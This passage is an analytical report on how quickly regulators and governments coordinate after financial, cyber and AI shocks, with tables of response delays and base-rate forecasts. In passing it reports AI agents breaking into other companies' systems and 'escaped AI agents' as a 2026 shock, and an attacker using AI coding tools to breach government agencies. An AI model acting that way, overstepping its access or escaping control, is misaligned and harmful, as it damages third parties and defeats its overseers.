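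The FSB revised those recommendations after TerraUSD, a large stablecoin that relied on an algorithm instead of conventional reserves, lost almost all its value in May 2022. The G7 group had left algorithmic stablecoins out of its 2019 report. The FSB (2022) published draft revisions on 11 October 2022 and the final version on 17 July 2023, day 1,490. In the final version, *High-level Recommendations for the Regulation, Supervision and Oversight of Global Stablecoin Arrangements* (2023), FSB members agreed that algorithmic stablecoins do not meet the standard because they have no effective way to stabilise their value.

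Libra ended about a year and a half before the final standard came out. Its backers, who had renamed it Diem, sold its assets in January 2022 without ever launching the currency. Diem's chief executive said talks with US federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead. Governments' early opposition therefore affected Libra more than the final standard did.

Other stablecoins kept growing, so the standard still had a purpose. By August 2025 they were worth just under $290 billion, almost three-quarters more than a year earlier. The FSB (2025) reviewed 29 jurisdictions that month, counting the EU as one, and found that only five had final rules for stablecoins: the Bahamas, Bermuda, the EU, Hong Kong and Japan. Eleven had no stablecoin framework. More of the 29 had final frameworks for other crypto-assets, eleven in total.

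The FSB reviewers said progress was slow largely because existing laws were a poor fit. Most regulators lacked powers designed for a privately issued coin that people can use as money, so they needed new legislation.

The US Congress passed its stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the main rules for the firms it supervises, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The rules and the act take effect on 18 January 2027, day 2,771. The agency left money laundering and sanctions for a separate rule, although the G7 group's 2019 list included money laundering.

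It is doubtful whether the American law still counts as a response to Libra, since a delay of seven years gives a government time to change its mind about a rule's purpose. The law's full title refers to "national innovation", and many of its supporters wanted to encourage dollar stablecoins, not to stop a foreign or corporate rival to the dollar.

### Five other rules and reviews

| Work | Trigger | First text | Final text | Takes effect |
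|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB work on cyber incident reporting | No single shock | Survey, 19 October 2021 | Recommendations, 13 April 2023; common format, 15 April 2025 | Voluntary |
| EU framework for systemic cyber incidents | No single shock | ESRB recommendation, 2 December 2021 | Decision to set it up, 17 July 2024 | In stages after July 2024 |
| DORA | No single shock | Proposal, 24 September 2020 | 14 December 2022 | 17 January 2025 |
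| AI Act | No single shock; ChatGPT changed the draft | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | In stages; general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 |
| Reviews of the 2023 bank failures | Run on SVB, 9 March 2023 | Basel Committee report, 5 October 2023; FSB report, 10 October 2023 | No new standard in either report | Does not apply |

A bank that operates in several countries may have to report the same cyber attack to several supervisors, each with its own definitions, deadlines and forms. The Financial Stability Board surveyed these differences and issued recommendations 541 days later. A common format, which lets authorities collect the same information in the same structure, came 1,274 days (about three and a half years) after the survey, even though the work was technical and met little political opposition. Authorities are still not required to use it.

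The ESRB had a related worry, that banking, insurance and securities supervisors had no common arrangement for coordinating with each other and with cyber agencies if a cyber attack began to threaten the financial system. The announcement that the EU's three supervisory authorities would set one up came 958 days, or more than two and a half years, after the ESRB's recommendation. The framework is mainly a way to communicate in a crisis.

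DORA took 1,576 days from proposal to application. The AI Act took 1,929 days from proposal to the start of the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. In both cases, negotiation took about half the time or more, and firms and regulators had the rest to prepare.

The Basel Committee and the FSB reported quickly on the bank failures of March 2023, publishing on day 210 and day 215 respectively. The Basel Committee described weaknesses in how the banks managed risk and how supervisors oversaw them. The FSB concluded that the international approach to failing banks was basically sound but needed better preparation. Neither report changed a standard. Governments can agree on what happened much more easily than on what banks should have to do differently.

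An international standard already covered one of the problems exposed in 2023. Since 2011, it has called for FSB members to have arrangements for funding a large bank while they resolve it. Switzerland had to create a public guarantee for such funding by emergency ordinance in March 2023. A peer review in the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, where it appears alongside documents from 2026, found that countries still had work to do on this part of the standard.

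### Rules that were already on the way

International bodies and the EU always have many rules in preparation. Some will come out shortly after a shock by coincidence and can easily look like a response to it.

| Text | Preceding shock | Apparent delay | When the work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had broken into other companies' systems | 3 days | Proposal in April 2021 |
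| ESRB recommendation on cyber coordination, published 27 January 2022 | Log4j | 49 days | ESRB adopted it a week before the flaw became public |
| FSB draft practices for AI in finance, 10 June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64 days | Very likely before the announcement |
| Basel Committee's update of its interest rate tests, July 2024 | Run on SVB | About 16 months | A 2016 standard called for regular updates |

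The FSB's draft practices are the least clear of these cases. By May 2026 the draft was due for publication in June, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. In October 2025 the FSB had sent the G20 a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance. Members are unlikely to have started and agreed on a draft within two months of the announcement, but they had time to change an existing one, and the passage on faster repairs may well be a response to the model.

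The blogger elmerdata writes in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* that the comment period closed on 22 July. At its median pace, the FSB would publish a final text in the second week of December 2026, about eight months after Mythos Preview. The first stablecoin recommendations took twice as long, but much of the difference would come from the FSB starting earlier this time.

Counting such cases as responses can badly distort an average. The first three texts in the table appeared within 64 days of a shock, whereas the FSB took 483 days to publish a standard that Libra did prompt. Counting all four as responses gives a median of 57 days, which might lead someone to expect a new standard within two months of the next shock. A better method is to check for a mandate, survey or draft from before day 0. If there is one, the delay mostly reflects when the shock happened to occur during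 work already under way.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the Parliament and the member governments were still working on the text. The final law, 561 days after that release, included such duties. That is fast for a new body of EU rules, and it was possible because legislators already had a bill to add them to. The figure also understates the time taken, since the member governments had begun drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out.

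The older rules are still valuable. Crisanto and colleagues list the international guidance that supervisors could draw on when frontier AI became a threat to banks, including 2016 guidance on protecting payment and trading systems, the Basel Committee's 2021 principles on keeping critical services running, and the FSB's 2023 recommendations on incident reporting. But supervisors may also face a shock that no existing guidance covers, as they did with Libra.

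### Do crises produce reform quickly?

The best evidence that regulators coordinate quickly after a shock comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. The G20's leaders created the Financial Stability Board 199 days later, on 2 April 2009, by enlarging an existing forum. The Basel Committee published Basel III, a much stricter set of rules on banks' capital and cash reserves, on 16 December 2010, 822 days after Lehman failed. That was quick for a rewrite of the main global rules for banks, since the EU took almost as long to negotiate its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) once it had a proposal.

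Putting Basel III into practice took much longer. The Committee did not finish the last major part until December 2017, and countries were still adopting it years later. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board told the G20 that it would shift its focus from developing policy to helping countries carry out what they had already agreed. In March 2026, Regulation Asia carried a report that progress on the remaining post-crisis reforms had slowed.

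The 2008 crisis was also exceptional because governments had spent enormous sums on rescues, voters were angry, and nearly every large economy was in trouble at once. Libra never caused a loss. The failures of 2023 were serious, but the authorities contained them in less than two weeks, and the pressure for new international rules faded. A successful emergency response can therefore slow reform by making it seem less urgent.

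The claim is mostly right about national emergency laws, which Switzerland wrote in a day, and about first joint reports, which took four months for Libra and seven for the bank failures. It is right about final international standards only after a very large crisis. Little evidence supports it for rules that firms in most countries have to follow.

### The EU action plan of July 2026

The European Commission adopted its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026, 91 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Commission describes the plan as "an initial and targeted response". It came out much faster than DORA or the AI Act because it lists actions that EU bodies will take rather than imposing legal obligations on others.

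| Action | Target date |
|---|---|
| Guidance from ENISA on AI-powered threats | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Better tools for handling software flaws | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Blueprint for access to AI models with advanced cyber skills | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| First campaign to repair critical open-source software | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
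| EU capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 |

The blueprint addresses the problem Europeans faced in June, when they lost access to Anthropic's newest models. It will suggest how AI developers can choose European organisations to receive restricted models, and what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws one. It will not require developers to give anyone access.

For binding rules, the Commission relies on laws it proposed before 2026, including the AI Act and DORA. The Cyber Resilience Act, which it proposed in September 2022, will require makers of software and connected devices to deal with security flaws throughout a product's life. The act applies in full from 11 December 2027, 1,913 days after the proposal. If another AI shock happens that autumn, the act will look like a quick response to it, even though the Commission proposed it five years earlier.

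The evaluation capacity is the most ambitious of the six actions. Most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU, so the Commission has few European experts to turn to. The new capacity would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Its results would help developers comply with the AI Act and help the Commission enforce it.

In its press release, the European Commission said it expected the capacity to be operational in 2027, but a factsheet from the European Commission (2026) seems to give that year as the date for launching the call for organisations to build it. If the capacity is operational in 2027, it will start work between 269 and 633 days after Mythos Preview. If only the call is launched that year, work could easily start in 2028, since the Commission would still have to choose a winner, which would then have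 to hire people.

Britain's experience suggests that the earlier date is possible. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and the institute was measuring the cyber skills of models before the end of that year. But the government built it as part of the state and could recruit directly, whereas the Commission plans to use an open call.

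Even an evaluation capacity that opens on time will be used to test different models from the ones that prompted it. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Crisanto and colleagues. If that continued from April 2026, the length would double almost twice by the start of 2027 and more than four times by the end of 2027.

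The evaluators might also find a danger that no existing law covers. If the Commission proposed a new law in January 2027 and it moved at DORA's pace, firms would have to comply from April 2031.

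## What makes coordination faster or slower

Six central banks agreed on extra dollar lending four days after the Credit Suisse emergency began, while the FSB took 483 days to agree on a standard for stablecoins. The table compares six cases on seven factors that may explain such differences. Each heading gives the number of days from day 0 to the joint text or, for SolarWinds, to the American accusation. Several entries are judgement calls.

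| Possible cause | Dollar swap lines, 2023 (4 days) | Five Eyes text on Log4j (13 days) | G7 text on frontier AI (42 days) | SolarWinds accusation (123 days) | FSB stablecoin standard (483 days) | Heartbleed (no joint text known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers in place | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed to accuse | Missing in most countries | Not needed for advice |
| Standing contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few |
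| Visible deadline | Markets opening on Monday | No | Scheduled meeting | No | Yes, but missed | No |
| Harm shared by the major powers | Feared | Yes | Feared | Mainly American | Feared | Yes |
| Agreement on the cause | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Secrecy | Helped preparation | Little | Few could test the model | Much secret evidence | Little | Little |
| Rivalry between states | None among the six | None among the five | Some friction | With the accused | China and Russia are members | Little |

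Legal powers mostly affect how fast an authority can give an order, since joint advice doesn't require them. CISA could order agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' software on day 0 because a law already allowed it, whereas the EU had no legal basis for cyber sanctions until 735 days after WannaCry.

The best evidence that standing contacts help regulators coordinate comes from comparing Heartbleed with Log4j. Both flaws affected every major economy and had an undisputed cause, but only Log4j led to a joint advisory. Several of the agencies that signed it did not exist in 2014, when Heartbleed was disclosed. Governments also took cyber security more seriously by 2021, so contacts may not be the only reason for the difference. Contacts also cannot explain why some joint texts took days and others more than a year, because the authorities had standing contacts in all five other cases.

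Deadlines seem to work best when officials cannot move them. Officials could not delay the Monday market opening after the Credit Suisse rescue, or the release hour that PHP's maintainers had announced. By contrast, the FSB set its own deadline for the stablecoin standard and missed it by three months.

Secrecy can speed up or slow down coordination. Working in private gave Swiss officials five months to prepare for Credit Suisse's failure, but secret evidence makes it harder for allies to endorse an accusation.

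The effect of rivalry is hard to isolate because most of these groups contain only allies. The FSB includes rivals, but it also had the hardest text to write. The G7 finance ministers, all from allied countries, agreed on a communiqué in May 2026 despite their disagreements. France's minister called the talks "sometimes difficult", according to The Standard.

How much each government commits itself to by signing is an eighth cause, missing from the table, that fits the cases at least as well as any of the seven. The central banks changed how often they ran an existing operation, and the G7 ministers promised to share information. The FSB's members had to agree on how to regulate a new kind of money.

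### The Chatham House study

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to explain why some crises lead to coordination. It argues that competition between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies have made binding global rules on AI close to impossible. A crisis might change that if governments have prepared for it.

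The researchers did desk research and, in 2025, interviewed crisis experts. They chose three cases that differed in global impact and government response.

The first is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. Chatham House attributes the success of the response to four conditions:

- The harm was symmetric, meaning that it hit all the major economies at once.
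- Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act.
- Officials understood how trouble spread from one bank to another.
- Emergency powers concentrated authority in a few hands.

In the second case, WannaCry, conditions inside Britain were similar, as the new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise to lead. The government later centralised its response to cyber crises. The attack changed little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

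COVID-19 is the study's example of failed coordination. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. Even the later Pandemic Agreement left important guidance non-binding or missing.

### What three cases can show

The three cases are enough to show that severe harm does not guarantee cooperation, since COVID-19 caused severe harm without producing a great deal of it. The cases also show plausible ways preparation could help, such as a central bank using a power it already has.

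Comparing 2008 with the pandemic cannot show which of the four conditions matters most, because all four were present in 2008 and several were missing during the pandemic. The researchers also knew how each crisis had ended when they identified the conditions. A fairer test would choose the conditions first and then apply them to crises that nobody had selected for the purpose. Chatham House itself describes its chapter as "not a comprehensive crisis audit".

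The cases in the table are a rough version of that test, and two of the conditions were not necessary for a quick joint text. Credit Suisse was one bank in one country, yet the swap lines followed within days. The Five Eyes agencies had no common authority over anyone when they published their Log4j advisory. But Chatham House was mainly asking what produces lasting international rules, which are much harder to agree on than an advisory.

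Existing institutions seem to speed up coordination the most, but only if they have powers of their own or their members are already willing to act together. In 2020, the World Health Organization used its existing emergency committee and formal procedure for declaring an emergency, but governments still acted separately.

Regulators can coordinate faster in a small group, but countries outside it have less say in the rules. Poorer countries, for example, had little say in the financial rules written after 2008, although the crisis had hurt them too.

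### What the G7 exercises rehearsed

Exercises are meant to build working contacts before an emergency. The G7 planned its first cross-border cyber exercise for June 2019, with 24 financial authorities taking part over three days. In the scenario, malware infected a technical component widely used in the financial sector, according to Insurance Journal's *G7 Countries Will Simulate Major Cross-Border Cyber Attack on Financial Sector* (2019).

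The G7 Cyber Expert Group held another exercise on 17 April 2024. Twenty-three finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, along with private firms. They practised communicating and coordinating during a large simulated cyberattack on financial companies and market infrastructure in all seven countries at once (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024)).

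The exercise that ended on 18 May 2026 brought together the same four kinds of authority and again simulated an attack on all seven countries. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) said it tested "key improvements" from earlier exercises but did not name the improvements. The clearest change afterwards was a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often.

Between the two exercises, the G7 Cyber Expert Group published two sets of advice that may have drawn partly on the first. *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* covers when to reconnect to an organisation that others have cut off after an attack. *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025) recommends keeping contact lists current, agreeing in advance on what triggers a joint response, and planning for a crisis in which normal communications fail. It also notes that small groups can decide faster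 but are more likely to leave out somebody important. On 31 July 2026 the G7 group added the *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex*, which sets no regulatory expectations.

There is no public evidence that these exercises have made a real response faster. The G7 has not published how long participants took to reach each other or to agree on a statement, so their speed cannot be compared with that of a real response. In July 2024, three months after the second exercise, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. This was a good opportunity to make the comparison, but no timings from the G7 authorities' response are known.

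Experience elsewhere gives some reason to expect practice to help. EU cyber bodies published joint texts faster as they repeated the format, though the later flaws were also easier to deal with. Swiss and foreign officials had worked through a resolution of Credit Suisse months before the emergency, but preparing for the failure of a particular bank is more useful than rehearsing an imaginary attack.

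An exercise can also prepare people for the wrong event. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The G7 scenarios all began with an attack, but when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, officials had to decide what to tell banks about the danger before any attack had happened.

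### Luck with the calendar

Timing helped considerably in arranging the first meetings about Mythos Preview. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the bankers "were in town for meetings that day" and that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, still could not attend, Bloomberg reported.

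The Treasury also happened to host a round table on AI in finance the same day. Senior people from banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators discussed productivity and efficiency, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). The next session was due to cover cybersecurity.

The spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank began six days later and ran from 13 to 18 April (IMF (2026)). They gave FSB members an occasion to discuss the model on day 8 and brought the model to a larger audience. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called for more attention to guardrails, and its financial counsellor, Tobias Adrian, urged governments to be ready to act as well as to write policy, according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026).

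The next table estimates what would have happened if each scheduled meeting had not taken place. The ranges are rough.

| Step | Actual day | Estimated day without the meeting | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials meet bank chiefs | 0 | 1 to 4 | Canada met its banks on day 3; CISA held its industry call on day 4 after Log4j |
| FSB members discuss the model | 8 | 13 to 55 | Members could have held a call; their next regular plenary was on day 55 |
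| Third jurisdiction issues a written warning | 38 | About 38 | Supervisors could write without meeting |
| G7 finance ministers and governors agree on a text | 42 | 55 to 84 | G7 leaders were due to meet in June |

If the bankers had not been in Washington, the bank meeting would probably have moved by only a few days, since officials could have used the telephone. Officials had also talked to Anthropic before the announcement and may have chosen a day when the bankers were in the city, so the timing may have been partly planned.

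The timing of the FSB discussion is the most uncertain. *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (Noonan and Hertzberg, 2026) reports that the board was gathering information from its members by 20 April, day 13, which it could have done by email. Officials saw no immediate crisis, which makes an emergency call less likely, and the next plenary did not take place until 1 June, according to *FSB Plenary highlights potential new vulnerabilities to financial stability* (PwC Plus, 2026). A discussion in the third or fourth week seems the best guess.

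Written warnings depended least on when meetings were scheduled. South Africa's came six days after the spring meetings ended, so conversations in Washington may have prompted it. Even if it had come two weeks later, Britain would still have been the third jurisdiction to issue one, on day 38.

A small change in the announcement date would have had a similar effect. If Anthropic had announced the model on 20 April, after the spring meetings, the G7 finance ministers would not have met for another four weeks, and the FSB plenary would not have met for another six.

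Meetings do not guarantee that regulators will focus on the shock, however. War in the Middle East dominated the April talks, and there were "far more questions than answers" about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026). The FSB chair's letter to the G20, published on 13 April (FSB, 2026), was also mainly about the conflict.

A scheduled meeting can also slow a response because it gives officials a reason to wait. The European Systemic Risk Board apparently waited for a quarterly meeting to issue its warning, and the FSB chair's August letter followed the G20's timetable. The G7 might have published its sentence on frontier AI before day 42 if no meeting had been due in May, though there is no evidence that anyone was pressing it to act sooner.

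### Proposals for the next crisis

Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before they are needed. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, a deal to phase down certain gases used in cooling. Governments had a full draft years before they had the political support to adopt it. A short agreement on whom to notify, drafted in advance, could have helped in June 2026, when the US government withdrew two Anthropic models without any known warning to its allies. Washington could have signed such an agreement without giving up its power to act.

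The study also proposes giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, forming teams of experts from allied institutes, and defining in advance what would trigger emergency powers. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by day 6, so it could plausibly advise other governments on a new model, though it would still need the developer's permission to examine it.

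*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies and governments spend too little on preparation because whoever pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. Mengesha borrows from three existing systems. The United States names a lead agency for each important sector of the economy, international health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for describing nuclear incidents.

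Naming a lead body for each type of AI crisis would settle who calls the first meeting. In May 2026 the G7 had at least two groups that could have led on a cyber shock, and a bank under attack might need help from both. The finance ministers assigned their own expert group to study frontier AI on 19 May, and eight days later the national cyber agencies met separately in Paris as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026).

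AI crises may not fit one type. Mengesha gives the example of a cyber attack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory. Naming a lead body would not give it power to issue orders, so doing so would speed up the first call more than the decisions that follow.

Mengesha proposes a registry where AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what they would do in a given scenario. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies that filed good plans might get easier access to public contracts, and those that broke their promises could forfeit a bond. Nobody has tried this for AI, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies often prefer to keep their plans vague.

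Mengesha, Collins and colleagues suggest a way to decide what to prepare first. They wrote scenarios for four kinds of AI threat and asked which government capabilities would help in each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the ranking methods they tried. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain a deployed model qualified in 32%.

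That difference suggests that coordination is often useful but rarely sufficient. The figures are only illustrative, though, because the team did the rating itself and rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each.

### Does quick agreement add anything?

Critics of these efforts can object that governments agree quickly only when they repeat what they have already said. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a related problem at the United Nations, where the need for consensus can weaken a text until everyone accepts it.

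The G7's record on AI supports the objection. In October 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and researchers, and address new cyber risks early. Seven months later, after Mythos Preview gave them a new reason for concern, the ministers asked the same group to map the risks, share information and identify good practice, which added little to the earlier advice.

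The ministers planned to go further and produce specific countermeasures before the G7 summit in June, according to Adnkronos' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026). Because the plan had a deadline, others can at least check whether the ministers met it.

Repeating advice can also help. Researchers who emailed operators about Heartbleed got more servers fixed, even weeks after the flaw became public, probably because each message reached the person responsible and named the machine to repair. Advice in a communiqué does neither, but the European Central Bank came closer in July when it wrote to the chief executives of particular banks to ask for a plan.

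## Base rates and a forecast for the next jump in AI cyber capability

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in past cases judged comparable, which are called the reference class. Base rates give a forecaster a starting point. Because so few technology shocks are on record, the choice of cases affects the forecast more than the arithmetic does.

### The dates in one table

Figures are in days from day 0. The sign > marks a censored case, where the response had not come when observation ended, so the figure is a minimum. Observation ends after a year, or on 5 December 2026 for the latest shocks. The exception is the stablecoin standard, which came after more than a year but has a firm date. The sign ≤ means "at the latest", and a dash means the response does not apply or has no reliable date.

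| Shock and day 0 | First alert | Meeting with firms | Parallel action | Joint action | Binding order | Attribution | New standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 7 April 2014 | 1 | – | – | >365 | 3 | – | >365 |
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | ≤1 | 0 | – | – | – | 220 | >365 |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | – | – | – | – | – | 233 | >365 |
| Libra, 18 June 2019 | – | – | – | 29 | >365 | – | 483 |
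| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | 0 | – | – | 123 | 0 | 123 | >365 |
| Exchange, 2 March 2021 | 1 | – | – | 139 | 1 | 139 | >365 |
| Log4j, 9 December 2021 | 1 | 4 | ≤12 | 6 | 1 | – | >365 |
| SVB, 9 March 2023 | – | – | 3 | See Credit Suisse | 1 | – | >365 |
| Credit Suisse, 15 March 2023 | – | – | – | 4 | 4 | – | >365 |
| SharePoint, 19 July 2025 | – | – | – | 3 | – | – | >365 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 17 | 0 | 38 | 42 | 56 | – | >242 |
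| Escaped AI agents, 30 July 2026 | – | – | – | >128 | ≤76 | – | >128 |
| PHP, 20 October 2026 | 1 | – | ≤2 | ≤2 | 6 | – | >46 |
| Lattice papers, 30 November 2026 | 3 | – | – | >5 | – | – | >5 |

Several entries could reasonably be different. The first alert on Mythos Preview is South Africa's letter, but counting the AI Security Institute's test results as a warning would change the entry from 17 to 6. The binding order in the same row is the executive order of 2 June, not the later directive to Anthropic, even though the executive order bound only federal agencies. The central banks' dollar operations followed both bank failures but count only once, under Credit Suisse. Texts from EU bodies count as joint action because those bodies represent many governments.

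| Response | Dated cases | Median day | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 8 | 1 | 0 to 17 |
| Meeting with firms | 3 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| Parallel action | 4 | 7.5 | 2 to 38 |
| Joint action | 8, plus 3 censored | 42 | 2 to 139 |
| Binding order | 9, plus 1 censored | 3 | 0 to 76 |
| Attribution | 4 | 180 | 123 to 233 |
| New standard | 1, plus 13 censored | None | 483 |

Most of these medians are the middle value. For example, the nine dated orders came on days 0, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 56 and 76, so the median is day 3. The median for joint action needs a different method, because ignoring the three censored cases would make governments look much faster than they were.

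### A yes-or-no question

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of a binding order within seven days of a shock. The table has ten cases with a usable entry, and an order came within seven days in seven of them. The obvious estimate is 70%, but the same method would give 0% or 100% whenever all the cases agreed, and nobody should be that sure after ten cases. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

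(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here k is the number of cases, out of n, in which the event happened. The result is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67%. The formula assumes that, before looking at any case, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. On the same assumption, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 39% and 89%.

The main problem, more than that wide range, is that the ten cases fall into two groups. All seven quick orders followed software flaws, intrusions or bank failures, for which somebody already had the power to act. The other three cases are Libra, Mythos Preview and the escaped agents, and none of them led to an order within a week. The formula gives 89% for the first group and 20% for the second. The 20% is very uncertain, since three failures in three cases are compatible with any rate from under 1% to 60%. But 67% would almost certainly be too high for a new AI model.

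### A waiting time

The usual question about joint action is how long it takes, but in some cases regulators have not yet acted together. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as researchers observed them.

For each day on which a joint action occurred, the Kaplan-Meier estimator calculates the share of cases waiting just before the action that went on waiting. It then multiplies all the shares so far to estimate the probability that a case is still waiting. A censored case counts among those waiting until its observation ends, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure.

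| Day | Cases still waiting | Share that went on waiting | Estimated share without joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 3 | 10 | 9/10 | 82% |
| 4 | 9 | 8/9 | 73% |
| 6 | 7 | 6/7 | 62% |
| 29 | 6 | 5/6 | 52% |
| 42 | 5 | 4/5 | 42% |
| 123 | 4 | 3/4 | 31% |
| 139 | 2 | 1/2 | 16% |

The estimated median wait is 42 days, when the estimated share of cases still waiting first falls below half. The median of the eight dated cases alone would be 17.5 days. The number of cases still waiting falls by two between days 4 and 6 because the lattice papers drop out on day 5. The escaped agents drop out on day 128.

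A standard 95% interval for the median time to joint action runs from day 3 to day 139, so eleven cases are too few to show whether it typically takes days or months. The estimated chance of joint action within a week is 38%, with an interval from 16% to 72%.

### Four biases in the record

The table consists mostly of famous cases. *Cyber Superstorms*, a blog post about flaws that force defenders into crisis mode for weeks, notes that attackers exploited only 0.5% of some 48,000 publicly disclosed flaws. Hardly any of the rest could have led to joint action. Even large incidents can be missing if there is no dated international response to enter. Crisanto and colleagues describe one such case, in which an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took data on up to 195 million people.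 SharePoint has a row mainly because EU bodies issued a joint text about it.

The blog post lists fifteen severe flaws from 2014 to 2025, which form a wider reference class. Thirteen came after December 2014, when the US government gained the power to issue binding directives to its agencies. According to the post and the 2021 Exchange directive, CISA issued an emergency directive for eight of the thirteen. The formula gives 60% for this class, compared with 89% for the seven software flaws, intrusions and bank failures in the table. Part of the gap is real, and part comes from counting only emergency directives, since CISA can also set a deadline through its catalogue of exploited flaws.

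All eleven jurisdictions in Crisanto and colleagues' comparison had responded to frontier AI in some way. Their list helps to date the third warning, but because it leaves out jurisdictions that did not respond, it can't be used to estimate how likely a randomly chosen country is to issue one.

Responses also influence one another, so the cases provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. The EU published its statements on SolarWinds and Exchange on the same days as the allied accusations, which is why 123 and 139 each appear twice in the table. Supervisors often pass on a cyber agency's alert instead of writing their own, so a late alert from CISA would delay several other responses.

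Finally, institutions have changed since Heartbleed in 2014, and leaving that case out moves the median for joint action from day 42 to day 29. European authorities have since added more contacts. According to PwC Legal, EU and national financial authorities had to name contact points for the EU's framework for systemic cyber incidents in July 2023, and the three EU supervisory authorities signed a cooperation agreement with ENISA on 5 June 2024.

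New York's financial regulator wrote to firms about the Microsoft Exchange flaws on 9 March 2021, seven days after their disclosure, according to the New York Association of Mortgage Brokers' *Department of Financial Services Issues Cybersecurity Alert to Regulated Entities* (2021). It took two days to write about a different flaw in 2023, and one day in August 2026 to warn about attacks on software for managing other companies' computers. The law firm Cooley, in *NYDFS Issues Real-Time Alert on Software Exploitation*, called the 2026 warning a notable departure from the regulator's usual approach, but the two earlier letters suggest that the regulator was already starting to work this way. The three letters fit a trend towards faster warnings, though the flaws differed and the regulator chose which ones to write about.

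### Two cases the table did not include

A fair test of a base rate uses cases left out of its calculation. The MOVEit breaches of 2023 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 are suitable because both affected organisations in many countries.

MOVEit Transfer is a program that companies and governments use to send large files. A criminal gang called CL0P began exploiting an unknown flaw in it on 27 May 2023 and stole data from its users. The maker, Progress Software, published a warning on 31 May, which is day 0. The next day the US agency CISA issued an alert, according to MeriTalk, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *MOVEit Transfer security advisory (AV23-303)* (2023). On 2 June Ireland became the third country to issue a warning, with NCSC Ireland's *Critical Vulnerability in MOVEit Transfer* (2023), so parallel action took two days.

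New York's supervisor notified its firms on the same day, according to Orrick's *NYDFS circulates advisory on file transfers* (2023). CISA also added the flaw to its catalogue on 2 June, which obliged federal civilian agencies to fix it. On 7 June (day 7), CISA and the FBI named the gang in *#StopRansomware* (2023). This advisory does not count as joint action because all its signatories were American. FINRA (2023), which oversees American brokers, passed the advisory on to its members on day 16.

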